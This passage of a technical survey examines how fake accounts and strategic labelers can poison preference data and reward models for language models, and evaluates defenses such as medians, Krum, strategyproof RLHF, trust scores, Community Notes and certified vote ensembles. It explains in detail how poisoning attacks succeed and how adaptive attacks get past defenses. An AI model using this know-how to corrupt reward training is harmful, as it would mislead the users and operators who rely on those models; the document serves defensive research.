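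Preference labels need less of this protection than unbounded numbers do. If 600 of 1,000 honest labels favour the plain answer, adding ten false labels against it lowers its share only from 60% to 59.4%, even with a simple average. Robust rules matter more for quantities the system calculates from labels, such as slopes and fitted weights, which can be far larger for some accounts than for others.

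This protection also reduces the influence of honest minorities. Suppose 10% of users care about a quality that doesn't matter to anyone else, so in one coordinate their slopes are 1 and the other users' are 0. The mean is 0.1, so training gradually learns the quality, but with the median, which is 0, it never does. A trimmed mean that drops 10% from each end also gives 0, while one that drops 1% gives 0.092. *Learning from History for Byzantine Robust Optimization* (2020) proves that both medians and Krum can fail to reach the best solution of simple problems even when every participant is honest.

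The same problem affects rare topics. In the booking-site example, at most 1,500 of the 10,000 honest users have labelled the relevant comparison. Most accounts' slopes would be close to zero in the direction that separates promotional answers from plain ones, so a median would discard the honest opinions along with the false ones. Krum would base each training step on the eight labels of a single account. *SpectralKrum* (2025) points out that when honest users form several clusters, the geometric median can be a compromise that represents none of them.

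Allouah and colleagues improve the weaker rules by first replacing each vector with the average of its $n-f$ nearest neighbours. With $n=10{,}100$ accounts and $f=100$, each average leaves out the 100 most distant accounts, which could be the fake ones or honest members of an unusual group.

### When four accounts are a majority

Four fake accounts among 10,004 make up 0.04% of users, far below any limit in the table. But if all four label a pair that only three honest users have labelled, they supply 57% of its labels. The median label is then for the promotional answer, even if all three honest users prefer the plain one. Many pairs in the CoPL survey have as few labels as this one.

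Switching to another robust rule doesn't help with so few labels. *Robust and Personalized Federated Learning for Aircraft-Engine Prognostics* (2026) notes that with four participants, a trimmed mean that drops one value from each end equals the median. Krum's formal guarantee requires $n\ge 2f+3$ participants to tolerate $f$ attackers, so it needs at least five to tolerate one.

Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Sparse Voting*, address this problem directly. Where nobody honest has scored an item, a single malicious voter controls its median. They therefore ask for a different guarantee, which they call Lipschitz resilience: removing any one voter changes an item's score by at most a chosen amount $L$. Their regularized median is the value of $z$ that minimizes

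$$\frac{z^2}{2L}+\sum_n|z-\theta_n|$$

where $\theta_n$ is voter $n$'s score. The first term pulls the result towards zero, and each vote can shift it by at most $L$.

Suppose a vote for the plain answer counts as +1, a vote for the promotional one counts as −1, and $L$ is 0.1. Three honest votes for the plain answer give a score of 0.3. The four fake votes lower it to −0.1, whereas they would move the ordinary median from +1 to −1. The promotional answer still wins, but by a margin too small to have much effect on a system that uses the size of the score.

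The drawback is that three honest users who fully support an answer also get only 0.3 for it, and it takes ten of them to reach 1. This hurts small groups and people with rare interests most. A second rule returns the ordinary mean once enough people have voted, but it would need 80 voters per item to do so at the same $L$. An operator could reach that number by pooling votes on similar answers. Allouah and colleagues also conjecture that no method with this kind of cap can always recover what a majority of active voters prefer.

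The cap applies to each account, so $F$ fake accounts can move a score by up to $FL$. For a hundred accounts, this bound is 10, which has no effect because scores range only from −1 to 1. Such a cap is useful only if accounts are expensive to create.

### How one labeler can ruin a policy

Real users with one account each may also exaggerate their preferences. A method is strategyproof if no labeler can get a better result by misreporting, whatever the others report. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) shows that existing methods, including one that maximizes the labelers' total reward, are not strategyproof.

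In their worst case, illustrated here with added numbers, ten labelers care only about accuracy, with a weight of 1, and an eleventh cares only about humour. Answer A scores almost 1 for accuracy and 0 for everything else. Answer B scores 0 for accuracy, 0.01 for humour and almost 1 for a third feature that nobody values. Under the labelers' true preferences, A is worth almost 10 in total and B is worth 0.01. The eleventh labeler now pretends to value the third feature with a weight of 10. B's reported total becomes 9.9995 and A's is 9.9990, so the system chooses B. Total welfare falls from almost 10 to 0.01, and the eleventh labeler gains 0.01.

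The trick works because the system accepts one person's preference as ten times stronger than anyone else's. Scaling every user's weights to the same size would stop it. LoRe does something similar by making each user's weights sum to 1. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) supports this reading by proving that when labelers choose without randomness, so that their choices reveal the direction of their preferences but not the strength, ordinary preference training approaches a strategyproof rule that settles each issue separately.

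### Why full strategyproofness costs so much

Kleine Buening and colleagues also prove that any fully strategyproof method can do $k$ times worse than the best policy, where $k$ is the number of labelers. The proof uses the Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem from the 1970s. Under that theorem, if at least three candidates can win an election and no voter can ever gain by misreporting their preferences, one voter must be a dictator whose favourite always wins.

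To apply it, they turn an election into a labelling problem in which each candidate becomes an answer. Each labeller gets a reward of 1 from their favourite, slightly less than 1 from their second choice and almost nothing from the rest. A strategyproof way of choosing answers would then also be a strategyproof election rule, so it must either follow one labeller or only ever choose between two answers.

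Suppose the method follows labeler 1, who likes A best and B second, while the other $k-1$ labelers like B best and A least. The method picks A, for a total reward of about 1, although B would have given almost $k$. A method limited to two answers fails when everybody wants a third. Choosing at random does not avoid the problem, because a later theorem by Gibbard extends the result to random choices. With 10,000 labelers, the worst case is one ten-thousandth of the best possible total. Real preferences are unlikely to be so extreme, but the theorem rules out a method that is both fully strategyproof and always close to the best policy.

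### The Pessimistic Median of MLEs

Kleine Buening and colleagues avoid the theorem by assuming that the system can adjust each feature of its answers independently. It could, for example, make answers shorter without changing how formal they are. The best policy then depends only on whether each feature's weight is positive or negative. Their algorithm, the Pessimistic Median of MLEs, has five steps:

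1. Fit a separate set of reward weights to each labeler's data by maximum likelihood (the MLE, or maximum likelihood estimate).
2. Draw a confidence region around each estimate.
3. Find every coordinate-wise median that could result from taking one set of weights from each region.
4. Score each policy by its expected reward under the least favourable of these medians.
5. Choose the policy with the highest score.

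The median removes the incentive to exaggerate. Suppose the median weight on formality is −0.2 and a labeler who wants formal answers has an honest weight of 1. That is already above the median, so reporting 100 instead changes nothing. Reporting a negative weight could only move the median further from what they want.

This argument is exact when the system knows everyone's reported weights. With estimates from $n$ labels per person and $d$ features, a labeler's gain from lying is at most a constant times

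$$\kappa_i\sqrt{\frac{d+\log(k/\delta)}{n}}$$

with probability $1-\delta$. Here $\kappa_i$ is unrelated to the robustness coefficient above. It measures how well labeler $i$'s comparisons cover everything the system might do. When labelers are honest, the shortfall in average reward is at most

$$c_1\sqrt{\frac{d\log(k/\delta)}{k}}+c_2\,k\,C\sqrt{\frac{d+\log(k/\delta)}{n}}$$

where $c_1$ and $c_2$ are constants and $C$ measures how well the labels cover the best policy. More labelers shrink the first term but enlarge the second.

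Eight labels per user are far too few for these bounds to be informative. With 10,000 users, six features and δ = 0.05, the square root in the first bound is 1.5, and reducing it to 0.1 would take about 1,800 labels per user. The second term of the other bound is about 15,000 before its constants are included, so that bound is uninformative for a reward that ranges from 0 to 1. The factor of $k$ may partly come from the method of proof, but no algorithm's worst-case error can shrink faster than $\sqrt{d/n}$.

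The first step of the algorithm can also fail. A user who labels eight comparisons can make 256 patterns of choices. With six features, 240 of those patterns can each be fit perfectly by some set of weights, unless the comparisons are specially arranged. Scaling up those weights always increases the likelihood, so the maximum likelihood estimate is infinite unless the operator caps it. The operator also has to learn the six features from everyone's labels beforehand, and the median doesn't protect that stage. Fitting weights to groups of users instead of individuals would supply enough labels, but fake accounts could join a group and corrupt its estimate.

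The guarantee also concerns a single labeler who misreports their preferences, so it doesn't cover a hundred fake accounts that sincerely report what their owner wants. The median still limits their influence, because a hundred accounts out of 10,100 can move it only about half a percentile from the middle honest value. This limit depends on honest accounts far outnumbering fake ones, so it disappears on a topic where few honest users have given informative labels.

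Even without an attack, using the median disadvantages honest users with strong minority tastes. If 60% of users mildly dislike a feature (−0.1) and 40% strongly like it (+1), the mean weight is 0.34 but the median is −0.1, so the system removes the feature. The proof of the bound assumes that the median approaches the mean as users are added. This holds when tastes are spread symmetrically around the mean, but in this example the gap would remain even with a million users.

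*Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025) offers a guarantee for groups instead of individuals. Its method aims to give each group influence in proportion to its size, so that small groups stay represented. A group with share $w$ of the population can raise the probability of its favourite answer to at most $(w+1)/2$ by misreporting. For an attacker with 1% of the users, that limit is 50.5%, and an attack that reached it would be very successful.

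### Influence that accounts have to earn

Another approach gives new accounts almost no influence and lets them earn more. In the Influence Limiter, which Paul Resnick and Rahul Sami published in 2007, each account starts with a small reputation, which limits how far its advice can move the system's prediction. Once the user gives their own rating, the account gains reputation if its advice would have improved the prediction and loses reputation if its advice would have made the prediction worse. An account can't lose more reputation than it has, so the net damage from all of an attacker's accounts can't exceed the sum of their starting reputations.

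With a starting reputation of 0.01, a hundred fake accounts could add at most 1 unit to the total prediction error over the life of the system. Honest newcomers would face the same limit. If each of their labels would reduce the error by 0.1, their reputation would grow by 10% per label, reaching 0.02 after eight labels and 1 after 49. Most users in the CoPL survey would therefore have almost no effect on anyone else, and the model would lose the sharing between users that makes eight labels per user enough.

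DSybil, which Haifeng Yu and colleagues published in 2009, handles any number of fake accounts by restricting when accounts gain weight. When a user confirms that an item was good, the accounts that recommended it gain weight only if the item did not already have enough support from trusted accounts. The method relies on a few very active honest users who have voted on many of the good items. A survey that gives everyone eight random pairs has no such users. A minority group may also lack them, in which case its members would wait longer for useful recommendations.

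*Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing* (2026) applies a similar idea to labels for language models. It calls a weighting rule truthful if honest feedback gives a worker more long-term influence or payment than misreporting does. This incentive works for workers who want lasting influence, but an attacker who cares about one topic can label everything else honestly and use the resulting trust to mislabel that topic. The operator should therefore limit how much harm an account can do to users in any single area, as well as overall.

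### Discounting copies

Clone-robust weighting divides influence among similar inputs, so copying an input doesn't increase its total influence. *Breaking the Illusion of Artificial Consensus* (Berriaud, Wangsutthitham and Wattenhofer, 2026) develops a version for social media posts that works with any measure of distance. The method links posts whose distance is below a given threshold, and posts with exactly the same neighbours form a class. It divides the total weight equally among the classes, then divides each class's share equally among its posts. The final weights are averages over all thresholds up to a maximum, α.

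If an attacker adds 90 exact copies of one post to a feed of ten unrelated posts, uniform sampling gives the message 91% of the feed. Clone-robust weighting leaves it with 10%, and further copies make no difference. For copies that lie within a distance ρ of the original, the simplest version limits the campaign's weight to

$$\text{original weight of posts within }\alpha\text{ of the target}\;+\;\frac{2|S|^2\rho}{\alpha}$$

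where $|S|$ is the number of posts before the attack. The second term grows quickly. With ten posts and ρ equal to a thousandth of α, it adds 20 percentage points. With 10,000 items, it stays below one point only if ρ is less than about $5\times10^{-11}$ of α, so at that scale the guarantee covers little more than exact copies.

The attacker can also make the accounts different from one another. Suppose an operator gives less weight to users whose labels resemble other users' labels, so that each group with identical tastes has the same total weight. If the honest users form two such groups, one of 9,000 people and one of 1,000, each group gets half the weight, which favours the minority. If a hundred fake accounts then join, each unlike all other accounts, there are 102 groups and the fake accounts hold 98% of the weight. The attacker only needs to vary their filler labels and keep their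 labels on the booking site consistent. Groups in real preference data would be less uniform, but a rule that rewards dissimilarity is dangerous when an attacker can easily create dissimilar accounts.

Similarity is also poor evidence of common control. *Epistemic Sybil Resistance* (Bara, 2026) proves that the content of reports can't in general reveal whether they are copies or independent agreement. In an experiment with language-model agents, a deduplication method's group count changed by 1.4 when the reports presented their evidence differently, but by only 0.04 when the number of independent sources changed fourfold. Honest users who agree for their own reasons can therefore lose influence while disguised copies keep theirs.

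### Trust scores learned from labels

In *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip*, each annotator's learned trust score $\alpha_k$ multiplies differences in the shared reward $R$, so the probability that annotator $k$ prefers $a$ to $b$ is

$$\sigma\big(\alpha_k(R(a)-R(b))\big)$$

A score near zero cancels the annotator's influence, and a negative score reverses their labels, so an annotator who consistently chooses the opposite answer still provides useful evidence. Reversing the reward and all the scores together leaves every probability unchanged, so the right version cannot be determined from the labels alone. The method therefore starts with equal trust in all annotators and depends on most of them being reliable to set the direction. It found the right direction in about 99% of synthetic tests that met this condition. Wullschleger, Zarharan and colleagues (2026) face the same ambiguity when estimating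 annotators' ability in *Learning from Crowds with Unsupervised Item Response Models*, and they start from the majority vote.

These scores are unreliable when estimated from only eight labels. If every pair has a reward difference of 1, an honest user contradicts the reward on more than four of the eight pairs about 3.7% of the time. In a survey of 10,000 people, about 370 honest users would therefore get a negative best-fitting score. The evasive fake account described earlier, with two contrary labels out of eight, would get a score of 1.1, slightly above the 1.0 that describes a typical honest user.

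The system is unusually harmful to people who sincerely prefer the opposite of what most people like. It gives them a negative trust score and then counts their labels as votes for the majority's taste. An operator of a personalized model could reduce the harm by estimating trust within groups of similar users and never letting it fall below zero.

### Keeping several candidate answers

If fake accounts outnumber honest ones, no method can reliably identify the right answer from the data alone. *Learning from Untrusted Data* (Charikar, Steinhardt and Valiant, 2016) shows that a system can instead return a short list that contains a good answer, which is called list-decodable learning. If a share α of the data is honest, the list needs roughly 1/α entries, and one of them will be within about $\sigma/\sqrt{\alpha}$ of the honest mean, where σ measures the spread of the honest data. With 30%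 honest data, the list has three or four entries and the error is about 1.8σ.

The method works because false data must either resemble the honest data, which limits its effect, or differ enough to form its own cluster. A small amount of verified data can then identify the right candidate, and the amount needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of candidates. If fake accounts overrun a group, the operator might keep one reward that favours promotional answers and one that favours plain ones, then use verified data from the group to choose between them.

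A list of candidates serves minorities better than a median does, because any group that is large and distinct enough can have its own candidate. Groups smaller than the chosen share have no such guarantee, and lowering the share lengthens the list and weakens the accuracy guarantee. A personalized system could use each user's labels to choose between candidates, but only if some of those labels concern the disputed topic. The theory also requires enough data to estimate the candidates, so it can't help with a single pair that has seven labels.

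### Community Notes

X's Community Notes is a working example of a shared-factor model that rewards agreement between opposing camps. Volunteers write notes on misleading posts, and other volunteers rate each note as helpful (1), somewhat helpful (0.5) or not helpful (0). According to Truong, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation*, Facebook and TikTok have adopted the same core algorithm. It predicts rater $u$'s rating of note $n$ as

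$$\hat r_{un}=\mu+i_u+i_n+f_uf_n$$

The constant μ is the general tendency to rate notes as helpful, and $i_u$ is the rater's generosity. The product $f_uf_n$ is high when the rater and the note lean the same way. The remaining term, $i_n$, is the note's helpfulness after allowing for partisanship. The algorithm fits these numbers by minimizing squared error, with penalties of 0.15 on the squares of μ, $i_u$ and $i_n$ and 0.03 on the squares of $f_u$ and $f_n$. Because the penalty on $f_u$ and $f_n$ is lighter, the algorithm tends to explain ratings by partisanship where possible. X publishes a note if $i_n$ is above 0.4 and $f_n$ is between −0.5 and 0.5.

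Ignoring the penalties, suppose μ is 0.17, raters are neither generous nor harsh, and two equal camps have $f_u$ of 0.8 and −0.8. If everyone rates a note as helpful, $i_n$ is 0.83 and $f_n$ is 0, so X publishes it. If only the first camp rates it as helpful, $i_n$ is 0.33 and $f_n$ is 0.63, so the note fails both tests.

Truong and colleagues ran X's open-source code on simulated ratings, with 10,750 raters and 20,000 notes. Some raters coordinated to mark down helpful notes that leaned one way and rated everything else honestly. Suppression of the targeted notes began to rise when these raters reached about 5% of the total. At about 20%, X's algorithm published none of the targeted notes that deserved publication, while notes on the other side were unaffected. When honest raters were polarized or chose notes according to their leaning, a coordinated group of as few as 5% of raters could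 suppress 90% of the targeted notes.

The algorithm filters out raters whose ratings match the final outcome less than two thirds of the time. In tests with uncoordinated raters who marked down every helpful note, the filter caught most of them while they were rare. It failed once they made up about 12% of raters, because by then they had changed the outcomes it judged them against.

These simulations do not show how often real groups manipulate Community Notes. The bad raters could recognize helpful notes perfectly, which makes the attack stronger than a real one. But the simulation also spread their ratings at random over the notes, which had 92 ratings each on average. If 1% of the raters all chose the same note, those 107 raters would outnumber the honest raters on a typical note.

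A reward model could use the same separation. The shared part of the reward would include only preferences found across several groups, and each group's other preferences would affect only its own members. In the earlier example with four isolated groups, an attacker needs 113 false labels to reach a tie in one group but about 450 to reach it in all four. The design would protect the shared default better than it would protect members of the group under attack.

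Requiring agreement between camps can also keep helpful notes from being published. Even when every rater was honest, the algorithm usually left at least 40% of them unpublished. A note that matters to one community may never win support from the other. The algorithm also uses a single dimension of disagreement, so it can't recognize a minority that differs from both camps in some other way.

### Fake hospitals in a health-records experiment

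*Trustworthy Blockchain-based Federated Learning for Electronic Health Records* (Tertulino, Almeida and Alencar, 2026) tested several of these defenses against growing numbers of fake participants. The researchers divided 546,028 hospital admissions from the MIMIC-IV database among ten simulated hospitals, which jointly trained a model to predict deaths in hospital. Each hospital kept its records and sent only model updates. After ten rounds, fake hospitals joined and sent their own updates.

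One of the defenses, FoolsGold, compares participants' accumulated updates and gives little weight to those that are too similar. The table shows the model's AUC, the probability that it ranks a patient who died above one who survived. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and the model reached about 0.89 with these defenses when there was no attack.

| Fake hospitals added to ten real ones | Coordinate-wise median | Krum | FoolsGold |
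|---|---|---|---|
| 5, trained on reversed outcomes | 0.883 | 0.889 | 0.893 |
| 10, trained on reversed outcomes | 0.186 | 0.113 | 0.892 |
| 10, identical random updates | 0.500 | Below 0.5 | 0.888 |
| 10, slightly varied random updates | 0.500 | 0.896 | 0.893 |
| 5, strongly varied random updates | Unaffected | Unaffected | 0.464 |

The median and Krum worked when a minority of participants were fake, but failed once half were fake and acted alike. FoolsGold worked even when identical fakes made up 60% of participants. Tertulino and colleagues then added independent noise to each fake hospital's update. This made the fake hospitals resemble each other less than the real ones did, so FoolsGold reduced the real hospitals' weight instead. By round 26, five fake hospitals held all of the influence.

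The same reversal could happen in a personalized reward model, where honest members of a taste group send similar updates because they like similar things. FoolsGold would treat this similarity as a sign of coordination and could penalize a small, close-knit community more than a varied set of fake accounts. The experiment's other conditions differ greatly from a preference survey. Each hospital had thousands of records, and the attacks that defeated the median and Krum needed at least as many fake participants as real ones. An attacker with 1% of the accounts in a survey could match or outnumber the honest users only on particular topics.

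The most reliable defense in the experiment was to check identity before examining any update. A trusted authority issued credentials to real hospitals, and the system rejected all 15,785 updates that fake hospitals tried to register during training. This result follows from the design, since the fake hospitals had no credentials. The identity check gave no protection when real hospitals misbehaved. After the two largest reversed their own outcomes, the average AUC fell to 0.411. Combining the identity check with the coordinate-wise median kept the average AUC at 0.893.

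Checking the identities of a reward model's users would make accounts harder to create, which would make a limit on each account's influence more effective. It would also exclude honest people who lack suitable documents or need to stay anonymous, unless the operator fitted individual weights for them without using their labels to learn the shared directions, as it could for flagged accounts.

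## Hardening graph models and proving limits on damage

Operators can also change the model itself so that false links and labels do less harm. Many such defenses have failed against attackers who knew about them. A certificate avoids this problem by proving that no attack within a stated budget can change a prediction. But certified budgets are usually small, and the training methods that make the proof possible lose much of the benefit of pooling.

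### Removing suspicious links

Attacks on graph neural networks mostly add links between unlike nodes, so several defenses try to remove or weaken those links. For each pair of linked papers in a citation network, Jaccard-GCN (2019) divides the number of words they share by the number that appear in either one, and deletes the link if the result is below a threshold. GNNGuard (2020) recalculates the weight of every link in each round of message passing. It gives more weight to links between nodes with similar embeddings and drops the weakest links.

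SVD-GCN, also from 2020, replaces the matrix of links with a low-rank approximation that keeps only the patterns with the largest singular values. Scattered false links mostly affect the weaker patterns, so the approximation removes much of their effect. It also removes legitimate patterns that few nodes share.

These methods can reduce accuracy more when the links contribute more to it. In *Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning*, Gosch, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained a GCN that classified 78.8% of papers correctly on Cora-ML and 83.7% on PubMed. Without links, the same network reached 74.0% and 73.1%, and on Citeseer it did better than the GCN. CoPL could lose more accuracy, since most of its advantage over a single reward comes from the graph.

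Users in a preference graph have no word lists to compare, so the operator has to compare learned embeddings, which the fake accounts helped train. Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding and Improving Adversarial Collaborative Filtering for Robust Recommendation*, tested one such method, StDenoise, on a LightGCN recommender for Gowalla with 1% fake users. Without a defense, the strongest attack put each target item in the top 50 recommendations for about 214 real users. StDenoise raised that number to about 389, though it halved the effect of a simpler bandwagon attack. It may have failed against the strongest attack because training pulls the embeddings of linked nodes together, which can make a well-designed fake link look more ordinary than an honest user's unusual choice.

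Low-rank cleaning could favour a concentrated campaign. If each account in a group labels $a$ pairs, and each of those pairs has $b$ labels from the group, the group's strongest pattern has a singular value of $\sqrt{ab}$. In the CoPL survey, with each pair treated as one item, the strongest honest pattern has a singular value of about 5.7. If 100 fake accounts label eight pairs each, putting five labels on each of 160 chosen pairs, their pattern has a singular value of $\sqrt{8\times5}$, or about 6.3, so the approximation would keep it before any honest pattern.

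### Attacks that take the defense into account

Most researchers tested these defenses with attacks designed for an undefended network. In *Are Defenses for Graph Neural Networks Robust?*, Mujkanovic, Geisler and colleagues (2022) instead designed an adaptive attack for each of seven popular defenses, including Jaccard-GCN, GNNGuard and SVD-GCN. All seven were less robust than their developers had reported, and an undefended GCN did better than some of them. SVD-GCN did worst, with accuracy falling to 24% in one setting and 9% in another.

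These failures make sense if the attacker knows the defense's rule. The attacker can get past a word filter by adding false links only between papers that share enough words, or past a low-rank approximation by choosing links that strengthen the patterns it keeps.

Few newer defenses have been tested against adaptive attacks, which are designed for the defense being tested. Gosch and colleagues tested their defense against false links optimized for a single GCN, and its accuracy hardly changed. They acknowledge that the attack was not designed for their defense, and they leave the design of a stronger attack as an open problem. Zhang and colleagues also used attacks that were not designed for their defense. Mujkanovic and colleagues offer their collection of attacked graphs as a preliminary test for new defenses. A defense that fails on those graphs is not robust, but one that passes still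 needs to be tested against an attack designed for it.

### Training on disturbed embeddings

Adversarial training leaves the links alone and makes the model less sensitive to errors in its embeddings. It minimizes

$$L(\theta)+\lambda\max_{\lVert\Delta\rVert\le\epsilon}L(\theta+\Delta)$$

where θ holds the embeddings of users and items. At each step, the method looks for the small disturbance Δ that raises the recommender's loss most, then trains the model to do well both with and without it. Poisoning also works by shifting embeddings, so a model that tolerates small shifts should be harder to manipulate.

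An early version called APR, from 2018, uses the same limit ε for everyone. Zhang and colleagues found that users with longer embeddings can tolerate larger disturbances before their recommendations get worse. Their method, PamaCF, therefore gives user $u$ the limit

$$\epsilon_u=\rho\,\sigma\!\left(\frac{\lVert e_u\rVert-\bar e}{\bar e}\right)$$

where $\bar e$ is the average length of a user embedding and ρ sets the overall scale. A user with an embedding of average length gets half of ρ, and one with an embedding twice as long gets 73%.

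The table shows results on Gowalla, which has 29,858 users. Recall measures how many of the places that users later visited were in their top 20 recommendations. The last two columns show the average number of real users who had each target in their top 50, calculated from the published rates.

| Model | Recall without attack | Users reached, bandwagon attack | Users reached, optimized attack |
|---|---|---|---|
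| Matrix factorization | 11.4% | 36 | 73 |
| With APR | 13.1% | 55 | 78 |
| With PamaCF | 13.5% | 19 | 24 |
| LightGCN | 12.5% | 191 | 214 |
| With APR | 12.7% | 99 | 196 |
| With PamaCF | 13.2% | 58 | 100 |

PamaCF reduced the attacks' reach by about half to two thirds and seemed to improve accuracy. Part of the accuracy gain may come from a weak baseline. The undefended LightGCN's ranking score was 8.3% on clean data but 10.3% on data poisoned by the optimized attack, and fake users should not improve recommendations that much. On that poisoned data, PamaCF's score was less than 1% higher than LightGCN's in relative terms.

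In a preference model, people who have given few labels may have shorter embeddings, so PamaCF would train with smaller disturbances for them and might protect them less. It also protects only the embeddings, so false labels in CoPL could still alter the language model's adapters.

### Trimming the labels that could do most harm

Yang and colleagues tested their defense, which removes the $K$ highest-impact preference pairs, and a softer version that keeps these pairs but gives them less weight. In the main tests, an attacker reversed 30% of 160,000 labels from the Stanford Human Preferences dataset, a far larger attack than most operators would face. The table shows the Kullback-Leibler divergence between each resulting model and one trained on clean labels, so lower values are better.

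| Defense | Random reversals | Highest-impact labels reversed | Targeted attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.041 | 0.155 | 0.289 |
| Trimming | 0.039 | 0.018 | 0.335 |
| Soft trimming | 0.037 | 0.064 | 0.320 |
| Penalty on drift from the starting model | 0.087 | 0.109 | 0.130 |
| Trimming and penalty | 0.092 | 0.080 | 0.118 |
| Correction for random noise | 0.010 | 0.304 | 1.079 |

Trimming worked when the attacker reversed exactly the labels that trimming removes, but it did slightly worse than no defense against the targeted attack. It removed only 42% of the targeted reversals, along with many informative honest labels. The correction for random noise was the best defense against random reversals but by far the worst against the targeted attack, so an operator who tested only with random reversals would have chosen it.

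On clean labels with the same $K$, trimming moved the model by 0.018, soft trimming by 0.007, and the penalty alone by 0.069. In other tests with budgets below 20%, the shift caused by the defense could exceed the harm from the attack. The defense could therefore do more damage than the attack for an operator who expects 1% of labels to be false.

Yang and colleagues also prove a bound for models that are linear in fixed features. For any set of at most $K$ reversals among $N$ labels, trimming keeps the slope of the average loss within

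$$B+\frac{K\,\delta}{N-K}$$

of its value on clean data. Here $B$ is the bias from trimming honest labels and δ is the largest effect that any remaining label could have. Dividing this bound by the curvature of the loss gives a limit on how far the trained weights can move. For fake accounts, the bound compares the poisoned model with one in which the same accounts had answered honestly.

The curvature is tiny when there are many features. With 800 false labels among 80,800 and the 384 features used in the experiments, the limit on weight movement that an operator can calculate in advance is at least 23. The targeted attack reversed 30% of labels and moved the undefended weights by about 31, so a limit of 23 for a 1% attack provides almost no assurance. With six features, such as the directions of a frozen shared basis, the limit could be as low as 0.36. The method may therefore be more useful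 for protecting a default reward fitted on such a basis than for protecting a large model.

### A vote between separately trained models

The simplest way to get a certificate is to partition the accounts and take a vote. The operator assigns each account to one of $T$ groups, using a fixed function of its account number, and trains one model per group. To choose between two answers for a user, the operator runs all $T$ models and takes the majority's choice.

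A fake account can corrupt only the model for its own group, however many labels it submits. If $n_1$ models choose the winning answer and $n_2$ choose the other, and $T$ is odd, the result survives any attack with up to

$$r=\left\lfloor\frac{n_1-n_2}{2}\right\rfloor$$

fake accounts. Suppose 51 models vote 38 to 13. Corrupting 12 of them can at most change the vote to 26 to 25, so no attack with 12 fake accounts can reverse the result. An attack with 13 could. The proof needs no assumption about what the attacker knows, but it requires that one account's group never depends on which other accounts exist. Otherwise a single new account could move honest users between groups and alter several models.

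This protection gives up most of the benefit of pooling. With 10,000 users, each model learns from about 196 people and 1,568 labels. In the full CoPL survey, a typical user shares a labelled pair with about 25 others, but within one group the average is 0.5. If 1% of users held a particular taste, each group would include about two of them, so most of the models would probably fail to learn it and the vote would favour the majority's taste.

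The budget is also small compared with the hundred accounts in the booking-site example. If those accounts were assigned to groups at random, they would reach about 44 of the 51 models. A result can be certified against all hundred only if the winning answer leads by at least 200 votes. With the same three-to-one split as before, that would take about 408 groups of 25 users each.

Personalization adds a difficulty that image classifiers don't have, because the labels of the user being served have to appear in every group. But if the operator trained all the models on everybody's labels, a fake account would corrupt all of them. The operator can avoid this by training the shared parts on separate groups and treating the user being served as a newcomer to each model, so that their labels set only their own embedding or weights.

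CoPL's method for newcomers would often fail here, because it needs an existing user who shares a preferred answer with the newcomer. With eight labels, about 62% of users would share no labelled pair with anyone in a given group. LoRe can fit a newcomer's weights without such overlap, though each of its 51 bases would still come from only 1,568 labels.

A vote gives a choice between answers, but reinforcement learning requires a numerical reward, so an operator could use the median of the 51 models' rewards. If an attacker corrupts 12 models, the median still lies between the 14th-lowest and 38th-lowest of the original rewards. This limit is useful only if the uncorrupted models give similar rewards.

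### Certificates for graph networks

In *Deterministic Certification of Graph Neural Networks against Graph Poisoning Attacks*, Li, Pang and colleagues (2025) adapted the vote to graphs with a method called PGNNCert. One version assigns each link to a group. The other treats every link as two one-way links and puts all of a node's outgoing links in the same group, so a fake node can affect only one model, even if it has thousands of links.

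With 50 groups, PGNNCert can certify a node's class against at most 25 fake nodes or, in the version that assigns links separately, 25 changed links. Twenty-five nodes are about 0.9% of Cora-ML but 0.1% of PubMed. The version that groups links by node lowered a GCN's accuracy from 73% to 68% on Cora-ML and from 86% to 85% on PubMed. With 60 groups on Cora-ML, 58.8% of test papers were classified correctly and certified against 25 changes. The guarantee is certain, unlike earlier ones that hold only with high probability, but the operator has to train dozens of models.

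PGNNCert doesn't cover false training labels, and it assumes that no fake node is a labeled training node. A fake account in a preference graph breaks this assumption because its labels supply both links and training examples. The guarantee has little value even on citation graphs. Gosch and colleagues found that a simpler network, which ignores links and so can't be affected by false ones, was more accurate than PGNNCert at every budget.

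Gosch and colleagues tried to make the groups more useful. With 80 groups on Cora-ML, each model sees about ten labels for seven classes, and the vote is right only about 40% of the time. Their method, ST-GPA, fills in missing data separately within each group:

1. It adds links between nodes that a first network confidently places in the same class.
2. It spreads the known labels along the links and keeps the most confident results as extra labels.
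3. It trains a network on these labels and adds that network's most confident predictions.
4. It trains the group's final model on the enlarged data.

Nothing passes between groups, so each false label or link still affects only one vote. The extra data brought accuracy back to roughly 70% to 80% when the attacker could change only labels or only links.

On a two-class version of Cora-ML, 66.5% of test predictions were correct and certified when the attacker could flip 5% of the training labels, though this varied widely between runs. The figure was 36.2% when the attacker could flip 10%. Both budgets are well above a 1% attack. Certificates against false labels and false links together are much weaker. On PubMed, a certificate using 250 groups can cover at most 125 changes, or 0.25% of the graph's labels and links. On the smaller graphs, the method could use only about ten groups and certified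 hardly any predictions against even one change.

In a preference survey, an account with eight labels also adds 16 links, or 24 changes in total. A limit of 125 changes would cover only five such accounts, so an operator should assign whole accounts to groups instead of separate labels and links. ST-GPA also depends on linked nodes being alike. In simulated graphs, it began to help when 60% of links joined nodes of the same class, and it worked well when the share exceeded 70%. The comparable share in CoPL's two-group survey is about two thirds, so the benefit might be modest.

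### Recommenders and continuous feedback

PORE, which Jia, Liu and colleagues published in 2023, trains many recommenders on random samples of users and combines their suggestions. It certifies that, with high probability, at least $r$ of the $N$ items it would recommend to a user without an attack remain after a given number of fake users join. The guaranteed number $r$ falls as the number of fake users grows. PORE addresses attacks that make recommendations worse in general. If $r$ is less than $N$, an attacker may still get a promoted item into one of the other places.

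Random sampling involves the same trade-off as fixed groups. If each sample contained 200 of 10,100 users, 86% of the samples would include at least one of 100 fake accounts, so a majority vote would provide no guarantee. With 50 users per sample, only 39% would include a fake account, but each recommender would learn from very few people.

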